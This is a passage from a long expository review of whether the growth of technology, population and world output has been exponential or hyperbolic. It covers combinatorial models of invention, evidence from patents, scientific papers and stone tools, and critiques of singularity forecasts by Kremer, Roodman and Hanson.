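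Their numerical example starts with 5,000 inventions, and an invention's chance of reuse halves after about 350,000 later ones. Early growth closely follows a hyperbola that would become infinite at time 250, and at time 200 the hyperbola is still only about 8% too high. But at time 250 the full equation gives only about 144,000 inventions, and growth later settles at about 200,000 inventions per unit of time. Even a long record of nearly hyperbolic growth is therefore weak evidence that a singularity is coming.

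This result depends on measuring an invention's age by the number of later inventions, not in years. If a constant share of inventions became obsolete each year, the singularity could still occur, because combining pairs would add inventions in proportion to the square of the usable stock, while obsolescence would remove them only in proportion to the stock. Obsolescence prevents an explosion only if new inventions push old ones out of use. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Jones cites a finding that more than 80% of technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. This suggests that few disappear entirely, but inventors may use the old ones only rarely.

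The TAP equation counts repeat discoveries as new items, so excluding them might also slow growth. Villani and Serra (2023), in *Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World*, tested whether this would stop the explosive growth. Their items are strings of the letters A and B. The model can join two strings, so that A and BB make ABB, or split one string in two. It starts with all 14 strings of up to three letters, performs one randomly chosen operation at a time, and counts a result only if it has never appeared before.

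Growth was still faster than exponential. The count closely followed an equation with one term for splitting and another, proportional to the square of the count, for joining. Exponentials fitted parts of the curve but not all of it. Growth was probably this fast because joining can produce the same string in only a few ways. A ten-letter string has only nine places where two shorter strings could have been joined, while the number of possible strings doubles with each extra letter.

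Villani and Serra then made strings more likely to take part in an operation if earlier operations had produced them more often. This slowed the discovery of new types, but growth kept the same explosive shape. In a third version, operations used up the individual strings involved, and the number of types levelled off. Designs resemble the strings in the first two versions, because using the design of a wheel doesn't use it up. Materials and researchers' time are more like the strings in the third. None of the versions distinguishes good strings from bad ones, so the simulations provide evidence about variety but little about usefulness.

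### Searching with AI

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl published a model in 2018 in which the scarce resource is the ability to search. As Clancy describes it, each researcher or team can reach only part of all human knowledge and looks for new combinations within that part. More combinations help at first, but as they multiply, researchers become less able to search them, so progress slows but never stops.

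This slowdown is an assumption of the model. As Jones notes, to prevent explosive growth, Agrawal and colleagues make the elasticity of new ideas with respect to combinations decline to zero. It has to fall all the way to zero, because if 1% more combinations always produced even 0.01% more ideas, the yield would double with every 100 new items and growth would still explode. If the yield instead rose with the logarithm of the number of combinations, it would be proportional to the number of items within reach, and with a fixed number of researchers, growth would be at most exponential.

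In this model, AI can help researchers by searching combinations of ideas and by finding existing knowledge they would otherwise miss. Agrawal and colleagues expect the benefit from searching to run out eventually, because there will be too many combinations for any AI to search. Just 266 ideas can be combined in about 10^80 ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent office's classification has more than 150,000 detailed categories. But better access to knowledge keeps helping however large the stock of ideas becomes.

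The argument about searching is strongest for an AI that checks every combination of every size. A billionfold increase in search capacity would then let it check all the combinations of only 30 more ideas. If useful inventions mostly come from pairs of ideas, the same increase would cover about 30,000 times as many ideas, and the limit could be a long way off. An AI that could predict which combinations were promising would also need to test far fewer of them. Clancy raises this possibility but suspects that the number of combinations would eventually become too large for such an AI too.

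### Comparing the limits

The table compares the models by which combinations they allow, what testing takes, and what a successful combination is worth.

| Model | Possible combinations | Testing | Value | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP equation | Sets of every size | Free, with repeated tries | Each success adds one item | Explosive |
| Weitzman | Mainly pairs, each tried once | Costs a share of output | Each useful idea adds equally | Accelerates, then exponential |
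| Jones | All recipes from ingredients that researchers add | Free for recipes | Only the best counts, with an exponential or similar tail | Exponential while the number of researchers grows exponentially |
| Solé and colleagues, power-law ageing | Sets of a given size, with old inventions used less | Free | Each success adds one item | Hyperbolic if i(1 − γ) is above 1 |
| Solé and colleagues, exponential ageing | Sets of a given size, mostly of recent inventions | Free | Each success adds one item | Nearly hyperbolic, then linear |
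| Villani and Serra | Joining two strings or splitting one | Free | Each new type counts equally | Hyperbolic, or levels off if strings run out |
| Agrawal and colleagues | All combinations of the ideas within reach | Limited by ability to search | Each discovery adds to knowledge | Slows but never stops |

Weitzman's and Jones's models both produce exponential growth, but their explanations are hard to combine. In Weitzman's model, testing takes substantial resources and each useful idea adds the same amount, whereas in Jones's, testing takes no resources and improvements become increasingly hard to find. Clancy points out that if testing used real resources in Jones's model, growth would slow, because the number of recipes to test would have to grow faster than exponentially while the resources could not. With an exponential tail, if the total number of recipes tested grew 4% a year, the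 best quality would rise by only 0.04 units a year, whatever its level. That is linear growth, the pattern that Jones, López-Salido and Philippon report for total factor productivity. Recombination can therefore be compatible with a falling percentage growth rate, but their finding doesn't establish that testing is limited by resources and improvements get harder to find, since other models also produce linear growth.

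## What counts of inventions, patents and tools show

The combinatorial models predict anything from linear growth to an explosion, depending on their assumptions, so researchers have to compare them with data on real inventions. The complexity of stone tools and the performance of information technology both accelerated when measured over long enough periods. The total numbers of US patents and scientific papers have grown roughly exponentially, with faster and slower spells. The number of basic technologies in the US patent system has grown at a declining percentage rate since about 1870, and papers and patents may also have become less disruptive, though researchers dispute by how much. Lists of historical milestones show the sharpest acceleration, but their compilers know more about recent events, which could produce the acceleration even if the true pace had been steady.

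### Stone tools and computers

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date when people began to build on what earlier generations had learned. They counted the steps in toolmaking methods. Their sample covered 62 methods from 57 sites, according to the news site ScienceAlert. For comparison, they counted the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, by people with no experience of stoneworking, and by random flaking. Those took between one and six steps.

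The oldest tools, from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, took two to four steps to make. From then until about 600,000 years ago, the range was four to seven steps. It then widened to between 5 and 18, as ASU News reports in *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). The maximum number of steps grew by 75% over the 1.2 million years to that point and by about 160% over the next 600,000, so the percentage growth rate roughly tripled. Three periods are too few to distinguish smooth acceleration from a single shift. Paige and Perreault favour a single shift because they think cumulative culture began about 600,000 years ago.

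The main bias is that only stone survives. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi, quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, points out that ropes, nets and wooden structures could have become complex earlier without leaving a trace. The longest method in a sample also tends to get longer as researchers examine more tools. The number of steps needed to make a tool measures its complexity, not how many kinds of tool there were. Conversely, *Complexity and technological evolution* warns against inferring complexity from counts. It cites an early study in which the number of outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields grew exponentially, which does not show that the contributions became more complex.

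Information technology has accelerated over a much shorter period. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) analysed six series on how well machines store, transmit and process information, three of them adjusted for cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Every series includes only machines that set a record. The data on computation run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

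Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve equivalent to dA/dt = k A^p and estimated p from the data. In all six series p was significantly above 1, so a plain exponential did not fit, but the margins of error on the singularity dates were too wide to be useful.

Nagy and colleagues then tried other shapes, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Two exponentials joined at a break scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, while a double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to show which shape was right. The three curves almost coincide over the years with data and diverge widely afterwards, so the series are good evidence that growth accelerated in the past but not that a singularity is coming. A single speed-up would also fit the data. They cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found a major break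 in the trend of computer speeds around the Second World War.

Later work gives more support to exponential growth within particular technologies. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, cites a 2013 study by Nagy and others as evidence that exponential trends are surprisingly common. The best-known example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years (Our World in Data, *What is Moore's Law?*, 2023). Gordon Moore originally proposed a doubling time of one year and lengthened it in 1975.

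This is compatible with the 2011 result. If each new technology improves exponentially but faster than the one it replaces, the record over a century bends upward on a logarithmic chart, even though each technology's own trend is a straight line. The 2011 result is about information technology, which people study partly because it has improved so fast, so the result may not extend to technology in general.

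### Lists of milestones

Some writers have looked for acceleration over billions of years. Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil, who both write about technological forecasting, are the sources of a list of 27 milestones that begins with the formation of the Milky Way and ends with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list of 20, starting with the origin of life. Researchers usually measure the pace of such a list as 1 divided by the number of years between one milestone and the next. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, fitted hyperbolas to both lists. Bellina and colleagues give them as

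Modis and Kurzweil: 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov: 1.886/(2027 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The first formula implies a gap of about 490 years between milestones in the year 1029, 49 years in 1929, and no gap at all in 2029.

Compilers remember recent events better, have more records of them, and divide them more finely. A hundred thousand years of the Stone Age may get one entry, while a historian of the twentieth century could easily suggest fifty. This recency bias can produce a hyperbola without any real acceleration. Suppose one noteworthy event happens every year, at a perfectly steady pace, and a compiler includes an event from a years ago with probability 1.3/a. Events from 100 years ago then have a 1.3% chance of inclusion, and those from a million years ago have about one chance in a million. The expected number of entries from between 100 and 1,000 years ago is

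1.3 × ln(1,000/100) ≈ 3

and it is also 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, and for every other tenfold range of ages. The entries follow the curve 1.3/(T − t), where T is the year in which the compiler writes the list. That curve is a hyperbola with its singularity at the compiler's own date.

The Modis–Kurzweil list looks very much like this. Here are its 27 milestones sorted by age.

| Years ago | Milestones |
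| --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 1 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 4 |

Apart from the two most recent ranges, the counts are all close to 3. A history that had really followed a hyperbola would give much the same table, so the list can't distinguish real acceleration from recency bias. Comparing lists compiled centuries apart could separate them, because a singularity caused by recency bias would move forward with the compilers, while a real one would stay at the same date. Modis, Kurzweil and Panov published their lists in the early 2000s, and the fitted singularities fall only about 25 years later. Recency bias would produce a date close to the compiler's own, while real acceleration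 could in principle have put the singularity in any century.

The dates in the list are also questionable. It dates the first stone tools to 2.2 million years ago, over a million years after the oldest ones in Paige and Perreault's sample. Bellina and colleagues count the ages back from 2020, which places the discovery of DNA's structure and the invention of the transistor in 1970. Both happened around 1950, so the ages are probably years before 2000. Moving every event by 20 years would also move the singularity by 20 years.

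### Patents

Recency bias can also distort data that nobody compiled from memory. Economists often judge a patent's importance by how many later patents cite it, but US patents have recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* that by 2018, Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had received 10 citations, one fewer than a 2002 patent for a method of swinging on a swing. When they built an index of innovation from the citations a patent receives in its first ten years, it showed almost no innovation before the 1940s.

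Kelly and colleagues compared the wording of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They scored a patent as more important if its wording differed from that of patents in the previous five years and resembled that of patents in the next ten. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent, for instance, was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which many later patents used heavily. They then subtracted each year's average score, labelled the top 10% of all patents as breakthroughs, and counted breakthroughs per person.

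The index rises in three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone and electric lighting. The second, from 1920 to 1935, came largely from plastics and chemicals. The third began in 1985 and came largely from computing, genetics and telecommunications. This pattern is neither a smooth exponential nor a hyperbola. The index measures breakthroughs per person, so if the population is growing, the number of breakthroughs rises even when the index is flat.

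The method does reasonably well at recognising famous inventions. About 250 historically significant patents ranked at the 74th percentile on average, although pasteurisation and Morse code came in the bottom fifth. Its main weakness for judging long-run growth is that it subtracts yearly averages. This removes the effects of changing language and poor scans of old documents, but it also removes any real rise or fall in the importance of the typical patent. The recent rise in software patenting may also inflate the last wave, because a patent looks influential if many similar ones follow it.

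*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) tracks the numbers of patents, technology codes and different combinations of codes in US patent records from 1790 to 2010. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, such as the use of high-temperature superconductors in measurement. Suppose five patents have the codes A, AB, AB, CDE and E. They contain five different codes but four different combinations, because AB occurs twice.

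The numbers of patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially and at similar rates until about 1870. After that, patents and combinations kept growing together, with about 60 new combinations for every 100 new patents, while the growth of codes slowed sharply. Youn and colleagues put the number of codes at about 150,000 in the late nineteenth century and 161,000 at the time of their study. Bellina and colleagues describe a steadier, linear rise until 1980, which also means that the percentage growth rate of codes fell.

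Inventors therefore seem to have relied increasingly on combining existing technologies. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, compared with about 12% by the end of the period. But the number of patents has grown far more slowly than the number of possible combinations. The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs, plus larger sets. At 60 combinations per 100 patents, nine million patents would contain only 5.4 million combinations of any size.

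Recent patents also tend to combine more closely related technologies. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes had all of them in a single broad class of technology. That share fell to about 30% after the Second World War but has since returned to about 50%. Meanwhile patenting surged, and more than half of all US patents date from after 1980. Solé and colleagues estimated p at between 1.5 and 2 for 1990 to 2010, during this surge, so the acceleration they found may partly reflect a rise in closely related patents.

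When examiners create a new patent code, they also apply it to older patents that used the same technology. This keeps the definitions consistent over two centuries, but the newest technologies may not have codes yet, which would make recent growth look too slow. This bias is unlikely to explain a slowdown that began in the 1870s.

### Scientific papers

The longest data series on science is the number of publications. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (*Growth rates of modern science*, 2020) combined four large databases, one of which goes back to 1665. They found that the total number of publications grew by an average of 4.1% a year, doubling about every 17 years, but the rate differed between periods.

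| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

Science grew fastest in the nineteenth century, slightly faster than it has since 1952. Its growth rate rose, fell and rose again, which is hard to reconcile with a hyperbola, though Bornmann and colleagues did not test one. They did test a curve that levels off towards a ceiling, and it fitted worse than an exponential.

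The early figures are the least certain, because three of the four databases start in the nineteenth century or later and the researchers had to estimate the missing years statistically. A bigger problem is that every paper counts equally, even though scientists can split one result into several papers, so more papers need not mean proportionally more knowledge. Bornmann and colleagues also cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998, which found that individual scientists had not become more productive after adjusting for co-authorship. The growth in papers therefore seems to come mostly from growth in the number of scientists, and is weak evidence about whether existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier.

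### The dispute over disruptiveness

If papers are multiplying but each contributes less, a count of papers exaggerates the pace of discovery. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They used the CD index, which measures whether later work cites a paper instead of the earlier work it built on, or alongside it:

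CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

- F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

If F is 10, B is 5 and R is 5, the score is 0.25. The maximum of 1 means that everyone who cited the paper did not cite its predecessors, and the minimum of −1 means that everyone who cited the paper also cited its predecessors.

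A paper with no recorded references gets a disruptiveness score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because it has no listed predecessors for later papers to cite. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that papers and patents with no recorded references largely explained the measured decline in disruptiveness. A bug in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 off the original charts, though they remained in the analysis. In an open database of about 40 million papers, 97% of those with a score of 1 had no recorded references. When Holst and colleagues checked random samples against the original documents, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references that the databases had failed to record.

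Such gaps became rarer as record-keeping improved, so the average score fell. When Holst and colleagues removed the entries without references, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They also added one variable to the original regression, marking whether an entry had any references, and the regression then explained 95% of the variation in papers' scores, up from 15%.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that this same regression still shows a large and statistically significant decline for both papers and patents. With tens of millions of papers, however, even a tiny trend would be statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more. In a later summary of their reply, they compare it to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. If the CD index barely distinguishes Nobel-winning papers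 from average ones, that gap is small, and so is the decline.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) inventories 105 studies, a large majority of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Its five authors include Park, Leahey and Funk. The studies are less independent than they might seem, since 27 of them use either Microsoft Academic Graph or SciSciNet, a database derived from it. Holst and colleagues found most of the missing references in SciSciNet.

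The studies that don't use citations are more persuasive. Bowen and colleagues, for example, analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Other studies found that early car models and mobile phones were more disruptive than later ones, which is less surprising because the first products of any kind have few predecessors to resemble. But disruptiveness rose in AI research after 2014, and highly disruptive patents became more common again after 2008, especially in information technology.

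The average has probably fallen, but by how much is still uncertain. A falling average would not mean that scientists are making fewer disruptive discoveries. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues (2025) of 41 million papers, in which the share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that annual number was constant throughout the period, the stock of highly disruptive work grew linearly while the total number of papers grew exponentially.

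## Population, ideas and the long record of world output

Few counts of inventions go back more than a few centuries. Estimates of world population go back a million years, and because most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, they also roughly indicate how much people could produce. Over that span, growth clearly sped up. Researchers disagree about whether it sped up continuously or in a few separate jumps. The explanation for continuous acceleration is that larger populations had more ideas, which made it possible to feed still more people.

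### The 1960 forecast

Population growth and new ideas reinforce each other. In an account that goes back to the economist Thomas Malthus, when farmers learn to get more food from the same land, more of their children survive, and the population grows until income per head is back near subsistence. A larger population in turn produces more ideas. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at once, though they can't share a single plough that way, and inventing it takes the same effort however many use it.

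Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people, unlike animals competing for food, can help each other multiply. They fitted a curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is world population and t is the year. The formula gives an infinite population late in 2026, and the paper's full title gives the date as Friday, 13 November. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simplest hyperbola, on which population doubles each time the years remaining until that date halve.

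The forecast was slightly too low for about three decades. The curve gives 5.0 billion people for the start of 1990, when the actual population was about 5.3 billion. But the growth rate of world population had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and Roodman notes that it has since halved. For the start of 2025, the curve gives 96 billion people, nearly 12 times the actual population.

The exact date was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) adds that the paper's discussion section predicts that social, biological or ecological limits will hold population down first. The paper was right that population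 growth had accelerated for a very long time, but it gave no economic explanation.

### Kremer's derivation

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one by putting the two halves of the loop into equations. Suppose output is

Y = A N^(1−s)

where A is technology, N is population, and s is the share of income that goes to the owners of land. The total amount of land is fixed, so income per head, A N^(−s), falls as people crowd onto it.

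1. Population adjusts until income per head is back at subsistence. N is then proportional to A^(1/s), and population grows 1/s times as fast as technology. Kremer's generous estimate of s is a third, so a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people.
2. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is gN, where g measures how inventive people are.
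3. Putting these together, the growth rate of population is (g/s)N.

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself. In the terms used earlier, the feedback exponent p is 2.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back to 1 million BCE. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The table compares this relationship with some of Kremer's data.

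| Year | Population (millions) | Recorded growth per year until next estimate | Growth at 0.52 points per billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.38% |
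| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule works fairly well from 1500 to 1960. Before that, it captures little except that early growth was very slow. Recorded growth was faster in the last millennium BCE than in most of the first millennium CE, and the Black Death turned it negative after 1300. The rule explains 92% of the variation in growth rates if every period counts equally, but only 62% if longer periods count for more. The first figure is higher because it depends mostly on the large changes of the last two centuries.

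Technology might also have accelerated for reasons unrelated to population. Kremer calculated that for technology's effect on its own growth to explain the record without population, a doubling of technology would have to make it grow about eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up by anything close to that much.

Making ideas harder to find weakens the result without necessarily reversing it. If technology follows the ideas production function, with the whole population as research labour, the feedback exponent becomes

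p = 1 + λ − sβ

With λ = 1, s = ⅓ and a β of 3, roughly Jones's estimate for the modern US economy, p is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. But Kremer also considers a version with capital, in which the land share s may be only a tenth. Then p is 1.7 and growth is hyperbolic. So the modern evidence that ideas are getting harder to find isn't enough to determine whether population growth was hyperbolic in the past, because the answer also depends on the land share.

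### Lands cut off by the sea

The history of the world as a whole provides only one test of the theory. Kremer found a second by comparing inhabited lands that were cut off from each other around 10,000 BCE, when melting ice at the end of the last ice age raised the seas. If larger populations invent more, the larger lands should have been more technologically advanced and more densely populated when Europeans reconnected them after 1492.

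| Land | Area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had neither boomerangs nor polished stone tools, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four lands that still had people, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

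Kremer's model fits the ranking of the regions by population density better than the sizes of the gaps between them. When Kremer set the model to reproduce the density of Europe, Asia and Africa, it correctly implied that Tasmania and Australia would barely change in 11,500 years. But it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate. It also required population to affect growth more than six times as strongly as in the world data. The regions also differed in ways other than size. Much of Australia is desert, for example, and Eurasia had many more large animals suitable for domestication. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size, so the test is decent evidence that isolation and small populations hold technology back, but weak evidence that growth is hyperbolic.

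### From population to output

Population stopped following the hyperbola in the 1960s, but output might have kept growing hyperbolically, since people were also getting richer. Andrey Korotayev and colleagues found that world output from the year 1 to the early 1970s closely follows a steeper curve, proportional to 1/(t\* − t)². A simple extension of the loop would explain the square. If population rises along 1/(t\* − t), and income per person above subsistence rises in proportion to population, then total income above subsistence rises with the square of population. The output curve has a feedback exponent of 1.5 in the growth equation.

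Fitting a smooth curve treats plagues and wars as errors of measurement that leave no trace on later growth. In reality, a plague leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a model in which shocks carry forward like this. Roughly,

growth rate = s Y^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is gross world product, s is a constant (no longer the land share), δ is a steady rate of decay as tools wear out and skills disappear, and B is the feedback exponent minus 1. The data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

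The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That makes p about 1.55, very close to its value in Korotayev's curve, and means that each doubling of output tends to take about two-thirds as long as the one before. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of never having such an explosion is about 1 in 10^69 in the fitted model, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make one possible but not certain. Chance has much more influence on simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. In a batch of twenty, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not by 5000 CE.

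These results hold up fairly well when the inputs change. Including data back to 1 million BCE, or using yearly figures after 1950, gives values of p between 1.43 and 1.63. Roodman also raised all the old figures by their estimated margins of error, then lowered them all, which moved the projected date of the explosion only to 2043 and 2050. This check is weaker than it sounds, because it shifts neighbouring figures in the same direction. The growth rate between two dates would change much more if one figure were too low and the next too high.

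The model does worse at predicting data that weren't used to fit it. When Roodman fitted it only to the data before each date, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Every observation since 1990 ranked low against the simulations. If the model were right, high and low rankings would be scattered at random, so these runs suggest that it fails to capture something about both the industrial revolution and the recent past.

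On a smooth curve with this exponent and a singularity in 2047, output would have grown about 2.6-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. The same curve implies growth of almost 9% a year by 2026, more than twice the average rate from 2000 to 2019. Roodman reads the model's infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could speed up greatly or collapse, not as a literal prediction. In one variant of the model, growth uses up natural resources and the economy does collapse.

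### A few steps instead of a curve

The economist Robin Hanson fitted the same kind of record with a series of exponentials in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). In his model, the world economy grows at a nearly constant rate for a long time, until a new and much faster mode of growth, which started out tiny, becomes large enough to dominate. Hanson prefers a version with three modes, and he adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier one for comparison.

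| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson then asked what would happen if one more transition like the earlier ones occurred. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the past speed-ups gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date is less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many as brain growth did, it would end in 2072. Hanson concluded that a transition within the next century was likely if the pattern held.

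The exponentials fit more closely than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 10%. But a closer fit was likely because they have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has at most three. A better test is to fit a model to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. A version that adds four exponentials together, fitted only to the years up to 1900, predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century. On Hanson's data, it grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth.

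The preferred version also seems to have overpredicted recent growth. It puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when output should have been growing 5.5% a year, about half the new mode's rate. On the usual measures, world output grew about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. Hanson's data add about 0.7 points a year for better and more varied products, but including that still leaves growth about a percentage point below the prediction.

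The estimate of a two-week doubling time rests on only three past ratios, one of which compares brain growth with economic growth. The model doesn't explain why the speed-ups should be similar in size. It is more useful for showing that a record that looks hyperbolic overall may consist of a few separate accelerations.

### How much of the record is guesswork

These fits can be no better than the data behind them, and the early data are poor. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for most dates between 10,000 BCE and the modern era. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones as saying that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

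Estimates of world population at a given date rarely differ by more than 30%, but they are often copied from one another. The economist Brad De Long, writing for Equitable Growth, warns that such agreement does not make them correct. In one climate-modelling database, the margin of error is 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. For earlier dates, researchers often multiply the area people lived in by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Estimates made this way rise as people spread to new continents, even if their technology does not change.

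Output is even harder to estimate than population. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) identifies only two serious attempts to estimate output over the long run, by De Long and Angus Maddison, and Maddison draws heavily on McEvedy and Jones for population before 1500. Neither De Long nor Maddison had direct measurements of ancient incomes for the whole world. De Long inferred them from population growth, using a relationship observed from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. Roodman set income at $400 per person in 10,000 BCE and assumed that, between Maddison's few early estimates, it rose with population. The ancient output series is therefore derived mostly from the population series and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

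A single doubtful figure can reverse the estimated trend in early population. Hanson took an estimate of half a million people for about 750,000 BCE from a 1984 paper. Roodman redid that paper's arithmetic and got 9.65 million. With Roodman's figure and the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE, the population would have shrunk by more than half between the two dates instead of growing about eightfold.

### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

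Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concluded that this evidence gives very little support for hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation only to population data up to 1700, the estimate of p ranged from about 0.8 to 1.5. That range includes exponential growth (p = 1), excludes Kremer's value of 2, and ends just below Roodman's 1.55. Radiocarbon dates, which some archaeologists use to track ancient populations, show bursts of growth in particular regions, though Garfinkel put the chance that they are useless for this purpose at about one in three.

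Garfinkel leans towards the view that the industrial revolution was a one-off change in how economies grow, and most prominent economic historians seem to agree. One reason is that it began in Britain, while China had something like 30 times as many people and little technological progress, which is odd if population determines the rate of progress. Another is that farming societies were limited by the energy they could get from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals, and coal removed that limit. Finally, modern countries have grown at very different rates for reasons unrelated to their size. South Korea has at times grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea, so institutions alone can hold growth back for decades, and perhaps they once did so everywhere.

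The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Garfinkel had undermined only one piece of the evidence. In Kremer's data, population growth roughly doubles, from about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 to 0.073% a year from then until 1600. But if there were 255 million people in the year 1, 50% more than Kremer's 170 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.047%, and the acceleration nearly disappears. Christiano accepted that the error could easily be that large, but pointed out that growth was much slower before farming and much faster after 1500. He added that a model of three exponentials uses more parameters and still fits the centuries after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials, and that American crops such as maize and potatoes gave growth in those centuries an unusual boost.

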